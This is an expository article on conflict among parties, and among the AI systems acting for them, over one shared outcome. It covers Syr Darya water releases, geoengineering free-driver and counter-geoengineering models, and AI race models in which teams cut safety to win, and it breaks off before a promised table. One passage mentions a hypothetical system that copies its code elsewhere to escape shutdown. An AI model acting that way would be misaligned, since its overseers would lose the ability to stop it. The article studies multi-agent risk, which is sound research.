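# Conflict over shared outcomes when AI systems act for parties who want different settings

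## What it means for parties to disagree about one shared setting

Some outcomes have a single setting that everyone affected must share. The planet has one average temperature, and a river that crosses a border has one rate of flow into the downstream country on any given day. States or groups that want different settings may each use AI systems to push the outcome towards the level they prefer, or to plan a response to a neighbour that has already done so. Whether AI then becomes a source of conflict is a question for game theory and experimental economics as much as for AI safety research. Much of the formal theory comes from work on solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and its results apply to AI only by analogy.

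### Two states on one river

Suppose an upstream state owns a large reservoir and wants to release the water in winter, when its people heat their homes with hydroelectricity. A downstream state wants the water in summer to irrigate its cotton. AI systems forecast the inflows and draw up the release schedules.

The dispute in this example is real, though the AI is still mostly hypothetical. Kyrgyzstan operates the Toktogul reservoir, which regulates the Syr Darya river for Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan downstream. *The Syr Darya River Conflict* (Abbink, Moller and O'Hara, 2005) recounts that Soviet planners released 75 percent of the year's water between April and September and had the downstream republics send fuel for the Kyrgyz winter. After independence in 1991, fuel prices rose quickly, Kyrgyz households switched to electric heating, and the summer share fell to an average of 45 percent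 over the decade. Farmers downstream ran short of water in summer. In winter, the frozen canals could not carry the extra flow, which sometimes flooded nearby land.

The summer share of the releases is a *shared outcome*, a result that is the same for all parties. A party's *preferred setting* is the level it likes best, written x_A for the upstream state and x_B for the downstream one. The two historical figures, x_A = 45 and x_B = 75, can stand in for these settings, although neither is a measured preference (Kyrgyzstan would probably have chosen a lower share if it had received no fuel). The *disagreement gap*, Δ, is half the distance between the two settings, here 15 percentage points.

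An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. If the summer share is the only thing at stake, every setting from 45 to 75 percent is Pareto-optimal, because any move within that range helps one state and hurts the other. A share of 90 percent is not, since both states would prefer a lower one. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out settings that both states would want to change, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining settings to choose.

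Side payments change the parties' incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a summer release leaves the upstream state 3 units worse off and the downstream state 8 units better off, while a delivery of winter fuel leaves the downstream state 4 units worse off and the upstream state 5 units better off. Each cell gives the upstream state's result first.

| | Downstream sends fuel | Downstream sends no fuel |
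|---|---|---|
| Upstream releases in summer | 2, 4 | −3, 8 |
| Upstream releases in winter | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one here is winter release without fuel: the upstream state would drop from 0 to −3 by releasing in summer without receiving fuel, and the downstream state from 0 to −4 by sending fuel without receiving summer water. Yet both would be better off exchanging summer water for fuel. The real bargain has the same weakness, and timing makes it worse, because Kyrgyzstan has to give up its water months before the fuel is due. According to Abbink and colleagues, all three countries broke their barter agreements. Fuel arrived short in quantity and quality, and in wet years the downstream states did not need the agreed water, which cut the fuel Kyrgyzstan received. Cooperation was probably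 still worthwhile. *Calculating the Benefits of Transboundary River Basin Cooperation* (2011) modelled the basin and found that every country did better with full cooperation under a draft agreement than with independent action.

From here on, *conflict* means costly action that parties take against one another and that leaves all of them worse off than some available agreement would. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal among parties whose interests partly overlap. On that definition, winter release without fuel is already conflict. The narrower sense requires one party to spend resources on thwarting another. Uzbekistan's decision to build reservoirs that catch Kyrgyzstan's winter water and hold it until summer is a borderline case, because Uzbekistan pays to undo a neighbour's choice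 but attacks nobody.

Parties can also disagree for years without conflict. In May 2026 the three countries signed a protocol on Toktogul releases for the following two months without any of them having to change its preferred setting. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan Agree on Toktogul Water Releases* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan had sent Kyrgyzstan more than 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity since the previous September, which let Kyrgyzstan hold water back for the summer.

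### Scarcity, free-riding and disobedient machines

Once the summer water has crossed the border, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan can still disagree over how much each may pump onto its fields. That is a dispute about dividing a scarce good, in which each country wants more but can have its own portion. The month in which the water arrives can't be divided this way unless a downstream state has enough storage to hold the water and release it when it chooses. Uzbekistan's planned storage, about 2.5 billion cubic metres against Toktogul's 14.5 billion, is too small for that.

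Free-riding arises over goods that everyone wants but would rather have others pay for. Both states want more flood warnings, for example, and the danger is that neither builds enough gauges. When parties disagree about the level itself, one may supply far more than another wants, and if the action is cheap, whoever wants the most can set the level for all (the "free-driver" effect). Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a test in which AI agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and in which even the best models kept the resource alive only 54 percent of the time. Those agents all lose if the lake collapses, so their failure to restrain themselves is weak evidence about parties who want the lake at different levels.

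Most AI safety research has focused on systems that do not do what their *principal* wants, the principal being the person, group or state on whose behalf the system acts. Even if this problem were solved completely, the two states could still end up in the worse equilibrium of the table above without either system malfunctioning. The upstream system would understand its government perfectly and schedule the water for winter, and the downstream system, just as faithful, would advise its government to withhold fuel and build storage.

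Hammond and colleagues write that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, likewise argue that harm can come from interactions between systems, or from the misuse of systems that are otherwise "aligned". A 2025 essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a scenario in which two states deploy agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence, each agent learns that aggression serves its goal best, and the exchange escalates. These arguments and scenarios establish that obedient systems are not enough to rule out conflict, but not how often conflict would occur.

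### Who instructs the system

The same disagreement takes a different form depending on who controls the AI. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe the use of AI as delegation, and their terms for it are now standard. They distinguish single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi delegation, where the first word refers to the number of humans and the second to the number of AI systems. An institution may count as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution is that united, and assuming that a state is would be a large assumption.

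**One system serving all parties** is multi/single delegation. The riparian states would jointly instruct one scheduler for the whole river. *China launches first hydro-wind-solar integrated operation AI model* (Lin, 2026) describes a model for the Yalong river basin that ties forecasts of water, wind and sun directly to decisions about the power grid. That model has one state-owned company behind it, whereas joint principals can give incompatible instructions, and the system must then follow one, combine them or stop. Joint principals must also agree on who may switch the system off. Critch and Krueger note that a shutdown could require the consent of every overseer or a request from any one of them. On the Syr Darya, letting any state stop the system would give each a veto over the schedule. A single scheduler may also have purposes of its own, as Moscow did in the Soviet period, when it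 profited from the rivalry between the republics by Abbink and colleagues' account.

**One system for each party** is multi/multi delegation, and Central Asia seems to be moving towards it. 24.KG's *Digital water accounting* describes a national platform that will automate Kyrgyzstan's irrigation planning. Downstream, Kazakhstan's prime minister ordered an AI project for monitoring, forecasting and distributing water, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan to Introduce AI in Water Sector by May, PM Bektenov Says* (2026). Neither report mentions Toktogul's releases, and the Kyrgyz platform may not use AI at all. Still, each government is acquiring a planner that serves only its own side, which puts the disagreement between the planners.

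If Kyrgyzstan let an AI system run Toktogul by itself, **one party's system would act on everyone**. Critch and Krueger's scheme classes this as single/single delegation, its simplest case, because it counts only those who give the instructions. That label doesn't reflect the difficulty for the farmers downstream, who live with the result.

This last arrangement may be temporary. Critch and Krueger propose, as a "multiplicity thesis", that soon after one party can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers may disagree over its use or sell copies, and rivals will try to build their own. A downstream state subject to its neighbour's scheduler has good reason to demand shared control of it or to commission its own.

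### Disagreements that evidence can settle

The river states disagree partly about facts, such as how much water will come this year and how much crossed the border last month. Errors can be large. Qazinform's *Central Asian countries agree on reservoir operations for 2026-2027* gives the inflow to one Kazakh reservoir over the 2026 growing season as 3.69 billion cubic metres, 840 million above the forecast, an error of nearly 30 percent. Better instruments can reduce these disagreements. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan plan ten digital gauges on the Syr Darya, five in each country, to end any disagreement about measured volumes, according to 24.KG's *Узбекистан и Казахстан установят гидропосты для учета трансграничных вод*.

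Theory supports some optimism about factual disputes. Critch and Krueger cite Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about two reasoners who start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. If each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows, and so on, their conclusions must be equal. Scott Aaronson later showed that such reasoners can agree to within ε by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, so agreement to within 0.1 takes about a hundred bits. The conditions are hard to meet, since governments that distrust each other do not start from the same beliefs, and each has reason to slant what it reports.

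Even with perfect measurements and forecasts, the two states would still disagree about whether a warm flat in Bishkek matters more than a cotton harvest in the Fergana Valley, because that is a disagreement about values. Critch and Krueger suggest that a shared AI system might handle it by weighting the parties' preferences. If each state's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred setting, and the system gives the upstream state a weight w between 0 and 1, the best summer share is w·x_A + (1 − w)·x_B. Equal weights give 60 percent, and a weight of 0.8 for the upstream state gives 51 percent. The states would then argue about w. Critch and Krueger also suggest looking for a plan that all sides will accept while they go on disagreeing, like the exchange of electricity for water.

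In practice, disagreements about facts and disagreements about values are mixed. A government that wants winter power has a motive to believe, or at least announce, that the reservoir is low. An AI forecaster that both sides trusted would prevent this and make the difference in values clear, which might make the bargaining easier or only more blunt.

### What AI might change

The Syr Darya agreements failed in the 1990s without any involvement from AI. Since people can have such conflicts on their own, AI is a source of conflict only if it adds something to them. The literature contains several proposals for what it might add, all of them still hypotheses.

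AI may make it easier for parties to act. Hammond and colleagues argue that it could help actors overcome the technical, legal and social barriers that now restrain self-interest, and that stronger tools for cyberattack, without equal progress in defence, could make coercion easier and harder to detect. On a river, AI mostly helps with planning, since a dam still costs as much to build. In the Chinese city of Ningbo, an AI model now runs a complete flood-control scenario in five to ten seconds, down from five to ten minutes, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026).

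AI may also add speed and reach. The Ningbo model updates its advice on releases every five minutes, while the ministers who signed the Toktogul protocol in May were not due to meet again until mid-June. If one side changed its schedule every few minutes and the other could object only at meetings weeks apart, much could go wrong in between. The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many firms drove the US stock market down by about a trillion dollars within minutes. An example of reach is the Yalong model, which covers a whole basin and, by Lin's account, extends inflow forecasts from fifteen days to sixty.

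A system may also keep carrying out an instruction after the drought or government that prompted it is gone. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of agents that can bind themselves, and Critch and Krueger ask what it means to shut down a system that can first send its code to another. This is much less of a worry for a dam, where someone can still work the gates by hand, than for software that runs in many places at once.

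Finally, AI may make intentions hard to read. The SIPRI essay points out that outsiders can barely observe the methods behind current agents, and that the same input can produce different outputs. A downstream government that sees an unexpected winter release could not easily tell whether a hostile instruction or a bad forecast caused it. But people can also withhold information without AI. According to Azattyk's *Электр менен жылытууга жаңы объекттерди кошууга салынган тыюу мөөнөтү узарды*, Toktogul's operator used to provide daily inflow and outflow figures, but it stopped publishing them openly in 2025 and now refers enquirers to state bodies such as the national security committee.

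Each of these properties could also help to reduce conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect that AI could help to solve conflicts by searching a larger space of possible settlements, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator, and they think that sufficiently robust systems might avoid some of the misjudgements that lead people to escalate a crisis. Monitoring would address the Syr Darya's central difficulty fairly directly, because a state that can verify its neighbour's releases and deliveries each week can make its own in smaller steps and risk less on each. It is less certain that the parties would want such a system. Hammond and colleagues add that the self-interest behind a dispute also gives each side a reason to adopt AI to gain an advantage over the other.

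## Models of several parties pushing one outcome in different directions

Only one state controls the dam on the Syr Darya, but economists who study solar geoengineering have worked out what could happen when several parties can all act on the same outcome. They usually have in mind aircraft releasing sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. We know this cools the planet because the average surface temperature fell by about half a degree for a year or two after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. It would also be cheap. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimate of around eight billion dollars a year to offset the warming projected for this century. He concludes that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody opposed it.

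### The free-driver effect

If the action costs nothing, and any party can add to the total but none can reduce it, each party adds more whenever the total is below its preferred setting. The Nash equilibrium is therefore the highest preferred setting in the group, and everyone else gets more than they wanted. Weitzman calls the party with the highest preferred setting the "free driver."

In an invented example, five countries of equal size prefer geoengineering levels of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5, and the outcome is 5. Weitzman counts a unit of excess as worse than a unit of shortfall because he thinks too much geoengineering is the greater risk, and he tentatively suggests a ratio of three to one. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the countries' losses total 12 at a level of 5, compared with 2 at the best level, which is 1, and 2.25 if no country acts. Weitzman proposes a supermajority vote on the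 level as a remedy.

The free driver can determine the outcome even when someone else runs the programme. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on climate risk and asset prices, applies the argument to a coalition that wants to offset only part of the warming above some threshold. That plan isn't credible, because the most vulnerable region able to act would offset more of the warming itself. The coalition may as well choose the free driver's level from the start.

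All of this assumes that nobody can undo what the free driver does. Weitzman writes that if others could freely reverse it, there would be anarchy and the outcome would be undefined. He sets that case aside because he considers counter-geoengineering difficult.

### Letting the other side push back

Counter-geoengineering means cancelling someone else's cooling by technical means. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, gave it a first analysis and distinguished two kinds. A country could release a warming agent such as a strong greenhouse gas ("countervailing") or disable the reflective particles ("neutralizing"). Nobody has built either. De Bolle and Kolemen (2024), in *Counter-Geoengineering*, argue that Russia could already use the first kind to cancel the cooling from the early years of a moderate programme, by letting leakage from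 its gas production and pipelines rise to around 25 percent. They call this cheap, although Russia would be venting gas that it could otherwise sell.

Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, worked out what follows if both sides can push. Their model needs only a few symbols. Party A pushes the outcome by an amount a_A and party B by a_B, where a negative number is a push downwards, and the shared outcome is the sum:

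x = a_A + a_B

Each party i loses something when the outcome misses its preferred setting x_i, and it also pays for its own push:

loss of i = (b/2)(x_i − x)² + (c/2)a_i²

Here b measures how much a party minds a miss and c how expensive it is to push. Both terms grow with the square, so a miss of 2 hurts four times as much as a miss of 1, and the tenth unit of push costs far more than the first. In the geoengineering case x is the number of degrees of cooling. (Heyen and colleagues write cooling as a negative number, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.)

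Party A chooses its push while taking B's as given. One more small unit of push moves x up by the same amount, which reduces A's loss from the miss at the rate b(x_A − x) and raises its cost at the rate c·a_A. A stops where the two are equal, and B does likewise, so in equilibrium

a_i = (b/c)(x_i − x)

Each party thus pushes in proportion to the remaining distance between the outcome and the setting it prefers. Adding the two equations and solving for x gives x = (b/c)(x_A + x_B) / (1 + 2b/c). When c is small relative to b, meaning that acting is a small burden compared with the harm of a miss, x is close to the midpoint between the two preferred settings.

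Let x_A = 1, x_B = −1, b = 1 and c = 0.1, so the disagreement gap Δ is 1. If only A can act, it pushes the outcome to about 0.91. A loses about 0.05 and B loses about 1.82, which is the free-driver effect with a small cost added. If both can act, A pushes by 10 and B by −10, so the outcome stays at 0. Each party loses 0.5 because the outcome is not where it wants it and another 5 on its own push, for a total of 5.5. Under a moratorium, each would lose 0.5.

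This is the *clash*. Neither party gains by reducing its push alone. If A cut its push from 10 to 9, it would save 0.95, but the outcome would move to −1 and A's loss from the miss would rise by 1.5. B is worse off with its new ability, since it loses 5.5 in the clash and lost only 1.82 when it could do nothing about A. Heyen and colleagues prove that B's ability to push back always leaves A worse off, and that it also leaves B worse off if the parties cannot cooperate and b/c is greater than about 1.62.

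A moratorium would save A and B 5 each, but it is not an equilibrium of this game, because if B keeps to it, A can break it and go back to losing 0.05. The exchange of summer water for winter fuel had the same structure.

### What happens when action gets cheaper

When the two preferred settings are Δ and −Δ, each party pushes by (b/c)Δ and spends b²Δ²/(2c) on it. Halving c doubles the spending, because each party pushes twice as far, which would have quadrupled the spending at the original c. Doubling Δ, and so the gap between the two settings, quadruples the spending.

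This is the model's most alarming result for anyone who expects AI to let parties act using few resources. It assumes that a party's willingness to use resources is the only limit on how far it can push. Suppose instead that neither party can push by more than 5, whatever resources it uses.

| Cost c | Push without a cap | Spending per party | Push with a cap of 5 | Spending per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
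| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.625 |

With the cap, waste grows as c falls to 0.2, then shrinks as c falls further. Below 0.2, both parties are already pushing as hard as they can, so lowering c only reduces the waste from the same stalemate. Lowering c increases waste only while the parties can also push further.

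Toktogul is a capped case because software cannot enlarge the reservoir or the turbines. A campaign to change what a worldwide platform shows its users may be closer to the uncapped case, if each additional automated account or complaint costs almost nothing. The platform can still impose a cap by limiting how many it accepts.

The cost of pushing may also drop for only one side. If A still pushes at c = 0.1 while B pays five times as much, the outcome settles at about 0.62 instead of 0. A loses about 0.8 and B about 3.9, so the total waste is smaller than in the equal clash, and B bears most of it. Heyen and colleagues find that as counter-measures become extremely expensive, the game turns back into the free-driver game. An agreement to act together towards a chosen level has the best prospects when pushing back is several times more expensive than pushing, and a moratorium when it is several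 times cheaper. Very unequal costs in either direction favour the clash.

Adding more parties does not reduce the effort each one wastes. If half of a large group prefers 1 and the other half prefers −1, the outcome again stays at 0 and each member still pushes by 10 in its preferred direction.

### When a moratorium is a poor agreement

Doing nothing is the best compromise between preferred settings of 1 and −1 only because of the numbers chosen. Suppose instead that both parties want the outcome to move in the same direction but by different amounts, with x_A = 3 and x_B = 1. The gap Δ is still 1, as are b and c.

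| | A's loss | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts, B cannot push back | 0.41 | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Clash | 6.60 | 4.50 | 11.10 |
| Moratorium | 4.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Joint-setting agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Under a joint-setting agreement, which Heyen and colleagues call a deployment treaty, the parties choose the pushes that minimize their combined loss. Here each pushes by about 0.98 and the outcome is 1.95. A moratorium ends the clash but leaves the outcome at 0, which neither party wants. The combined loss under a moratorium is more than four times the loss under the agreement, and it is also higher than the loss with an unchecked free driver.

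The threat of a clash does give A a reason to accept a joint setting. As a free driver, A loses 0.41, which is less than the 0.60 it would lose at the joint setting. Once B can push back, A would lose 6.60 by refusing. Heyen and colleagues regard this as the main way in which counter-geoengineering might do good, since it gives the free driver a reason to cooperate without anyone using the technology.

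B loses 0.50 under either a moratorium or a joint setting, so it is indifferent between them. If the two preferred settings move a little further apart, to 3.2 and 0.8, B loses 0.32 under a moratorium and 0.71 under a joint setting, and will hold out for the moratorium. The combined loss is then 5.4 instead of 1.5. A could easily pay B to accept the joint setting, which would reduce A's loss by more than 4 and raise B's by only about 0.4. But Heyen and colleagues rule out side payments, arguing that they are often politically unacceptable. The electricity that Kazakhstan sent to Kyrgyzstan before this summer's water releases is such a payment, so the assumption is probably too strict for some disputes.

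### Which agreement the parties will accept

Heyen and colleagues call an agreement stable if every party prefers it to what would happen without it. When both agreements are stable and the parties rank them differently, Heyen and colleagues assume that the parties adopt the moratorium, since doing nothing is the status quo and a natural choice. The outcome then depends mostly on the gap.

Suppose b/c is 10 and the average preferred setting is 2. If Δ is below about 0.1, both parties push the same way and there is nothing to counteract. Between about 0.1 and 0.2 they clash, because B would rather push back a little than share the cost of a joint programme. From 0.2 to 1 the parties act together, and above 1 they agree on a moratorium. The clash occurs at fairly small disagreements because at large ones it would be so ruinous that both sides accept something else.

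If c halves again, the range of gaps that produces a clash also halves. Making action easier therefore makes a clash less likely as well as worse, but it makes a clash less likely only if the parties can sign an agreement and rely on it.

To estimate where the real world might fall in their model, Heyen and colleagues put money values on the parameters. They based b on research on temperature and economic growth, scaled to an economy the size of the United States, and c on cost estimates for stratospheric sulphur. The resulting values are b = 17.95 and c = 8.35 billion dollars per degree squared, with an average preferred cooling of 2.1 °C. With these values, the model produces a clash for gaps between roughly 0.4 and 0.9 °C, a joint setting for gaps from there up to about 1.8 °C, and a moratorium for larger gaps. Without counter-geoengineering, the joint setting occurs only for gaps between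 about 1 and 2 °C, and a free driver determines the outcome at most other gaps.

They leave Δ open because it is the hardest value to measure. In one illustration, two countries had average temperatures of 16 and 10 °C before global warming added 3 °C to each. If both would grow fastest at 13 °C and want that temperature, Δ is 3. If each would be content with a temperature halfway between 13 °C and its old average, Δ is 1.5. The first value leads to a moratorium and the second to a joint setting, so the forecast depends on an unknown value.

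By the same formulas, the moratorium is better for the two countries taken together than the free-driver outcome only when the gap exceeds about 2.9 °C. When the gap is between 2 and 2.9 °C, the ability to push back leads to a moratorium that leaves them worse off overall than the free driver would.

With n countries the equilibrium has the same form, and each country pushes by (b/c)(x_i − x). Heyen and colleagues simulated seven countries, one of which wanted strong cooling while six wanted a moderate amount. The free driver again appeared when no country could push back, and the clash appeared when at least one could. A moratorium needed the consent of all seven, and the threat of a clash made it attractive even to the country that wanted the most cooling. Full joint setting appealed to that country much less, because the other six countries' preferences outweighed its own in the calculation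 of the common level, but smaller coalitions of the free driver and some of the others were often stable. A clash was bad for the group as a whole, except that in groups of five or more, with wide disagreement and expensive action, the ability to push back sometimes raised total welfare even without cooperation.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

This model treats signed agreements as binding, but real states can abandon them, as the Syr Darya states repeatedly did. In *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, Lehmann (2022) models two countries playing a similar game repeatedly, following earlier work by Bas and Mahajan. They cooperate until one breaks the agreement, then clash forever. Whether the agreement lasts depends on how much each country cares about the future.

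In the example above, where the preferred settings are 1 and −1, each party loses 0.5 in every round in which both keep a moratorium. Breaking it cuts a party's loss to 0.05 for one round but raises it to 5.5 in every later round. The moratorium therefore holds if each party weights the next round at least (0.5 − 0.05)/(5.5 − 0.05), or one twelfth, as much as the present one. In general the fraction is 1/(2 + b/c). It gets smaller as a given action adds less to a party's loss, and it does not depend on how far apart the parties' preferred settings are.

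Lehmann reaches matching results in a version of the model where geoengineering also endangers everyone. The stability of the best agreement does not depend on the countries' preferences. It falls when countries think the technology is riskier, because they would use less of it in a clash, making the clash a weaker punishment. Almost everyone now considers geoengineering too risky to try. Lehmann infers that as research reduces that fear, the world may pass through a stage in which countries are willing to use it but too cautious for the threat of a clash to hold an agreement together.

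The argument depends on each side noticing a breach and responding in the next round. Lehmann writes that the incentives would change radically if deviations could go unnoticed. This is probably the most serious difficulty in applying the result to AI systems. A fleet of aircraft is hard to hide, but someone watching a platform or a market from outside may not be able to tell a rival's automated push from ordinary traffic.

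### Assumptions that matter

In the model, every party knows what the others want, which makes bargaining look easier than it is. If B prefers a setting of 1 but announces −1, the joint setting falls from 1.95 to 0.98, and B's true loss falls from 0.50 to about 0.01. A has the same reason to ask for a higher setting than it wants. For the parties to exchange preferences honestly, they would need some way to check them.

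The outcome also has only one dimension. A country may care more about rainfall than temperature, and Heyen and colleagues say that adding rainfall could widen the disagreement or soften it. It softens when there are two outcomes and two ways of acting on them, so that each side can get most of what it cares about. Winter electricity and summer water could be such a pair.

Timing matters a surprising amount. In the clash, both parties choose at once. Suppose instead that A moves first, B replies, and A cannot respond. In the example with preferred settings of 1 and −1, A foresees the reply and pushes by only 1.6. B answers with −2.4, and together they lose about 2 instead of 11. Parker and colleagues used a simple sequential game in which the threat of a reply deters A completely. Heyen and colleagues object that B could also act first, in which case both sides act, and that nothing in the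 technology guarantees either side the final move. Their objection seems right for two states that can revise their programmes every year.

This may be even more true of two automated systems. Suppose each system responds only to the other's latest move, without planning further ahead. A pushes by 0.9, B responds with −1.7, A goes to 2.5, and by the twenty-fifth move the latest push exceeds 9. Governments that reviewed their policies monthly would take about two years to reach that point, while systems that revised their plans every five minutes, as the flood model in Ningbo does, would take about two hours. The two-hour figure applies only if whatever the systems are acting on responds that fast, and the climate does not.

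Critics of the free-driver story mainly object that the game leaves out other ways states can stop a neighbour, such as sanctions or an attack on its airfields. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a programme large enough to cool the planet by 1 °C by mid-century, which would take at least a hundred specialised aircraft that do not exist today. About ten states could build such a fleet, but only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition. SRM360's *Unilateral deployment*, a guide for general readers, likewise says that constraints on powerful countries would weaken their incentive to act alone.

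This is a good objection to the idea that a small, desperate country could set the world's temperature, but its force depends on how badly the free driver wants to act. With a preferred setting of 1, acting alone leaves A better off by about 0.45 than doing nothing, so any punishment larger than that deters it. With a preferred setting of 3, the gain is 4.1, and the punishment has to be nine times as large. Weitzman was thinking of the second kind of country, one whose harvests are failing. The objection also doesn't remove the danger between the two strongest states. Horton and colleagues say that nobody can know in the abstract whether the United States and China could stop each other, and that a dispute between them over such a programme could be very dangerous. That leaves a two-player game, which is the case Heyen and colleagues studied.

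### From geoengineering to AI

The players in the model of Heyen and colleagues are governments, so applying it to AI systems is an inference. The inference is reasonable when several systems act on one outcome, each can push it in either direction, and more effort has more effect. In laboratory experiments with versions of the game, the players were people.

In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) suggested training an AI agent to control the climate by managing aerosol injections. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns which ones earn the highest score, or reward. This agent would decide once per simulated year how much to inject into each of 73 latitude bands. With ten possible amounts for each band, there are 10^73 combinations, too many to search by hand. A full climate model takes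 about 15 hours to compute one year, so the agent would train on a fast neural network that imitates it. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) cites this proposal and a later study that also used reinforcement learning.

The choice of reward decides whose preferred setting counts. In the simplest version that Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold propose, the agent is penalised for how far rainfall and temperature have moved from their pre-industrial averages in the place on Earth where they have moved most. This protects the worst-hit region, which many people would find fair, but it ignores the preference of a country that has come to like its longer growing season, because the agent treats the old climate as everyone's preferred setting. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold mention that designers could add weights for population or resilience. The states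 would then argue about the weights, as with a shared scheduler for a river.

In *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*, Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) let two automatic controllers act on one simulated climate. Each has its own target, such as the global temperature or the strength of the Indian monsoon, and neither receives information about the other's actions. Once a year, each controller compares the climate with its target and adjusts its aerosol injections, up to a cap, based on the current gap and the sum of past gaps. These are simple feedback rules like a thermostat's, so the experiment concerns automation more than AI.

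When both controllers ran without interruption, the climate stayed fairly steady, although the actors did not always reach their targets. When political instability made an actor stop and start, temperatures swung and actors missed their targets, or one actor free-rode on the other. The actors did not clash, but their controllers could only inject cooling particles, so an actor that found the world too cold could do no more than stop injecting.

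Two controllers of this design with different temperature targets would probably do worse than the governments in the clash model if each controller could also warm the planet. Those governments stop pushing when the next unit costs more than it is worth. A controller that adds up past misses has no such stopping point, because its rule does not include cost. While the temperature stayed between the two targets, both sums would keep growing, and the controllers would push harder against each other every year until they reached their caps.

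## Race models and the failure of bargaining

In the clash, every party could influence the outcome and none could stop the others from doing so. Suppose instead that one AI system will soon be able to set the outcome alone. Its owner will get the setting it prefers, and everyone else will have to live with it. Parties that want different settings then have a reason to finish such a system first, even if that means skipping some of the tests. Most models of this race are already about AI, so they need less adapting than the work on geoengineering. But they rarely specify what the winner does with its system, so applying them to a disagreement over a setting takes an extra step.

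### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model that later papers often cite. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 in a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

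Suppose, with invented numbers, that each team values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, and that a team's safety level is the probability that its win is safe. Two evenly matched teams each win half the time at full safety. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.8 while its rival stays at 1, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected value of staying at full safety is 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e), or 1 − 0.5e. The expected value of cutting is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3(1 − e), or 0.86 − 0.3e. Cutting safety therefore raises the team's expected value only if e exceeds 0.7.

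The rival can cut too. If both do, their chances are even again and the probability of disaster is 20 percent.

| This team | Its rival | Payoff at e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety | Full safety | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Cuts | Full safety | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Full safety | Cuts | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Cuts | Cuts | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

At e = 0.3, a team does better with full safety whatever its rival does. At e = 0.9, it does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does, so both teams end up with 0.44 when they could have had 0.55. When e is between 0.375 and 0.7, each team does best by matching the other. There are then two Nash equilibria, one safe and one dangerous, and the result depends on what the teams expect of each other.

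If the winner's system will choose a shared setting, e can naturally be read as growing with the disagreement gap, since a loser suffers more the further the winner's preferred setting is from its own. This is an interpretation, because Armstrong and colleagues take e as given, although they suggest that agreeing on common aims would lower it. If losses grow with the square of the distance, as in the clash model, doubling the gap could raise e from 0.2 to 0.8, which in the example makes two careful teams reckless.

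The same reading also limits where the model applies. Enmity (e) is measured relative to a disaster, and no government would sensibly accept a one-in-five chance of catastrophe to move a river's water from winter to summer, so e is close to zero for a single setting of that kind. A race requires either a setting that matters almost as much as survival or a system that would also bring its owner other large benefits.

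### Information and the number of teams

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team makes a small cut ε in its safety level s, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now win with a riskier system. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that value exceeds 1. Danger therefore increases with enmity and the number of teams, and decreases with μ.

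If every team knows every capability, the best team always wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from gambling. Say its lead is d. The runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to s − d, which it will do if s − d is better than the s(1 − e) it gets by losing. The leader prevents this by setting s = d/e, so a narrow lead means little safety. With μ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

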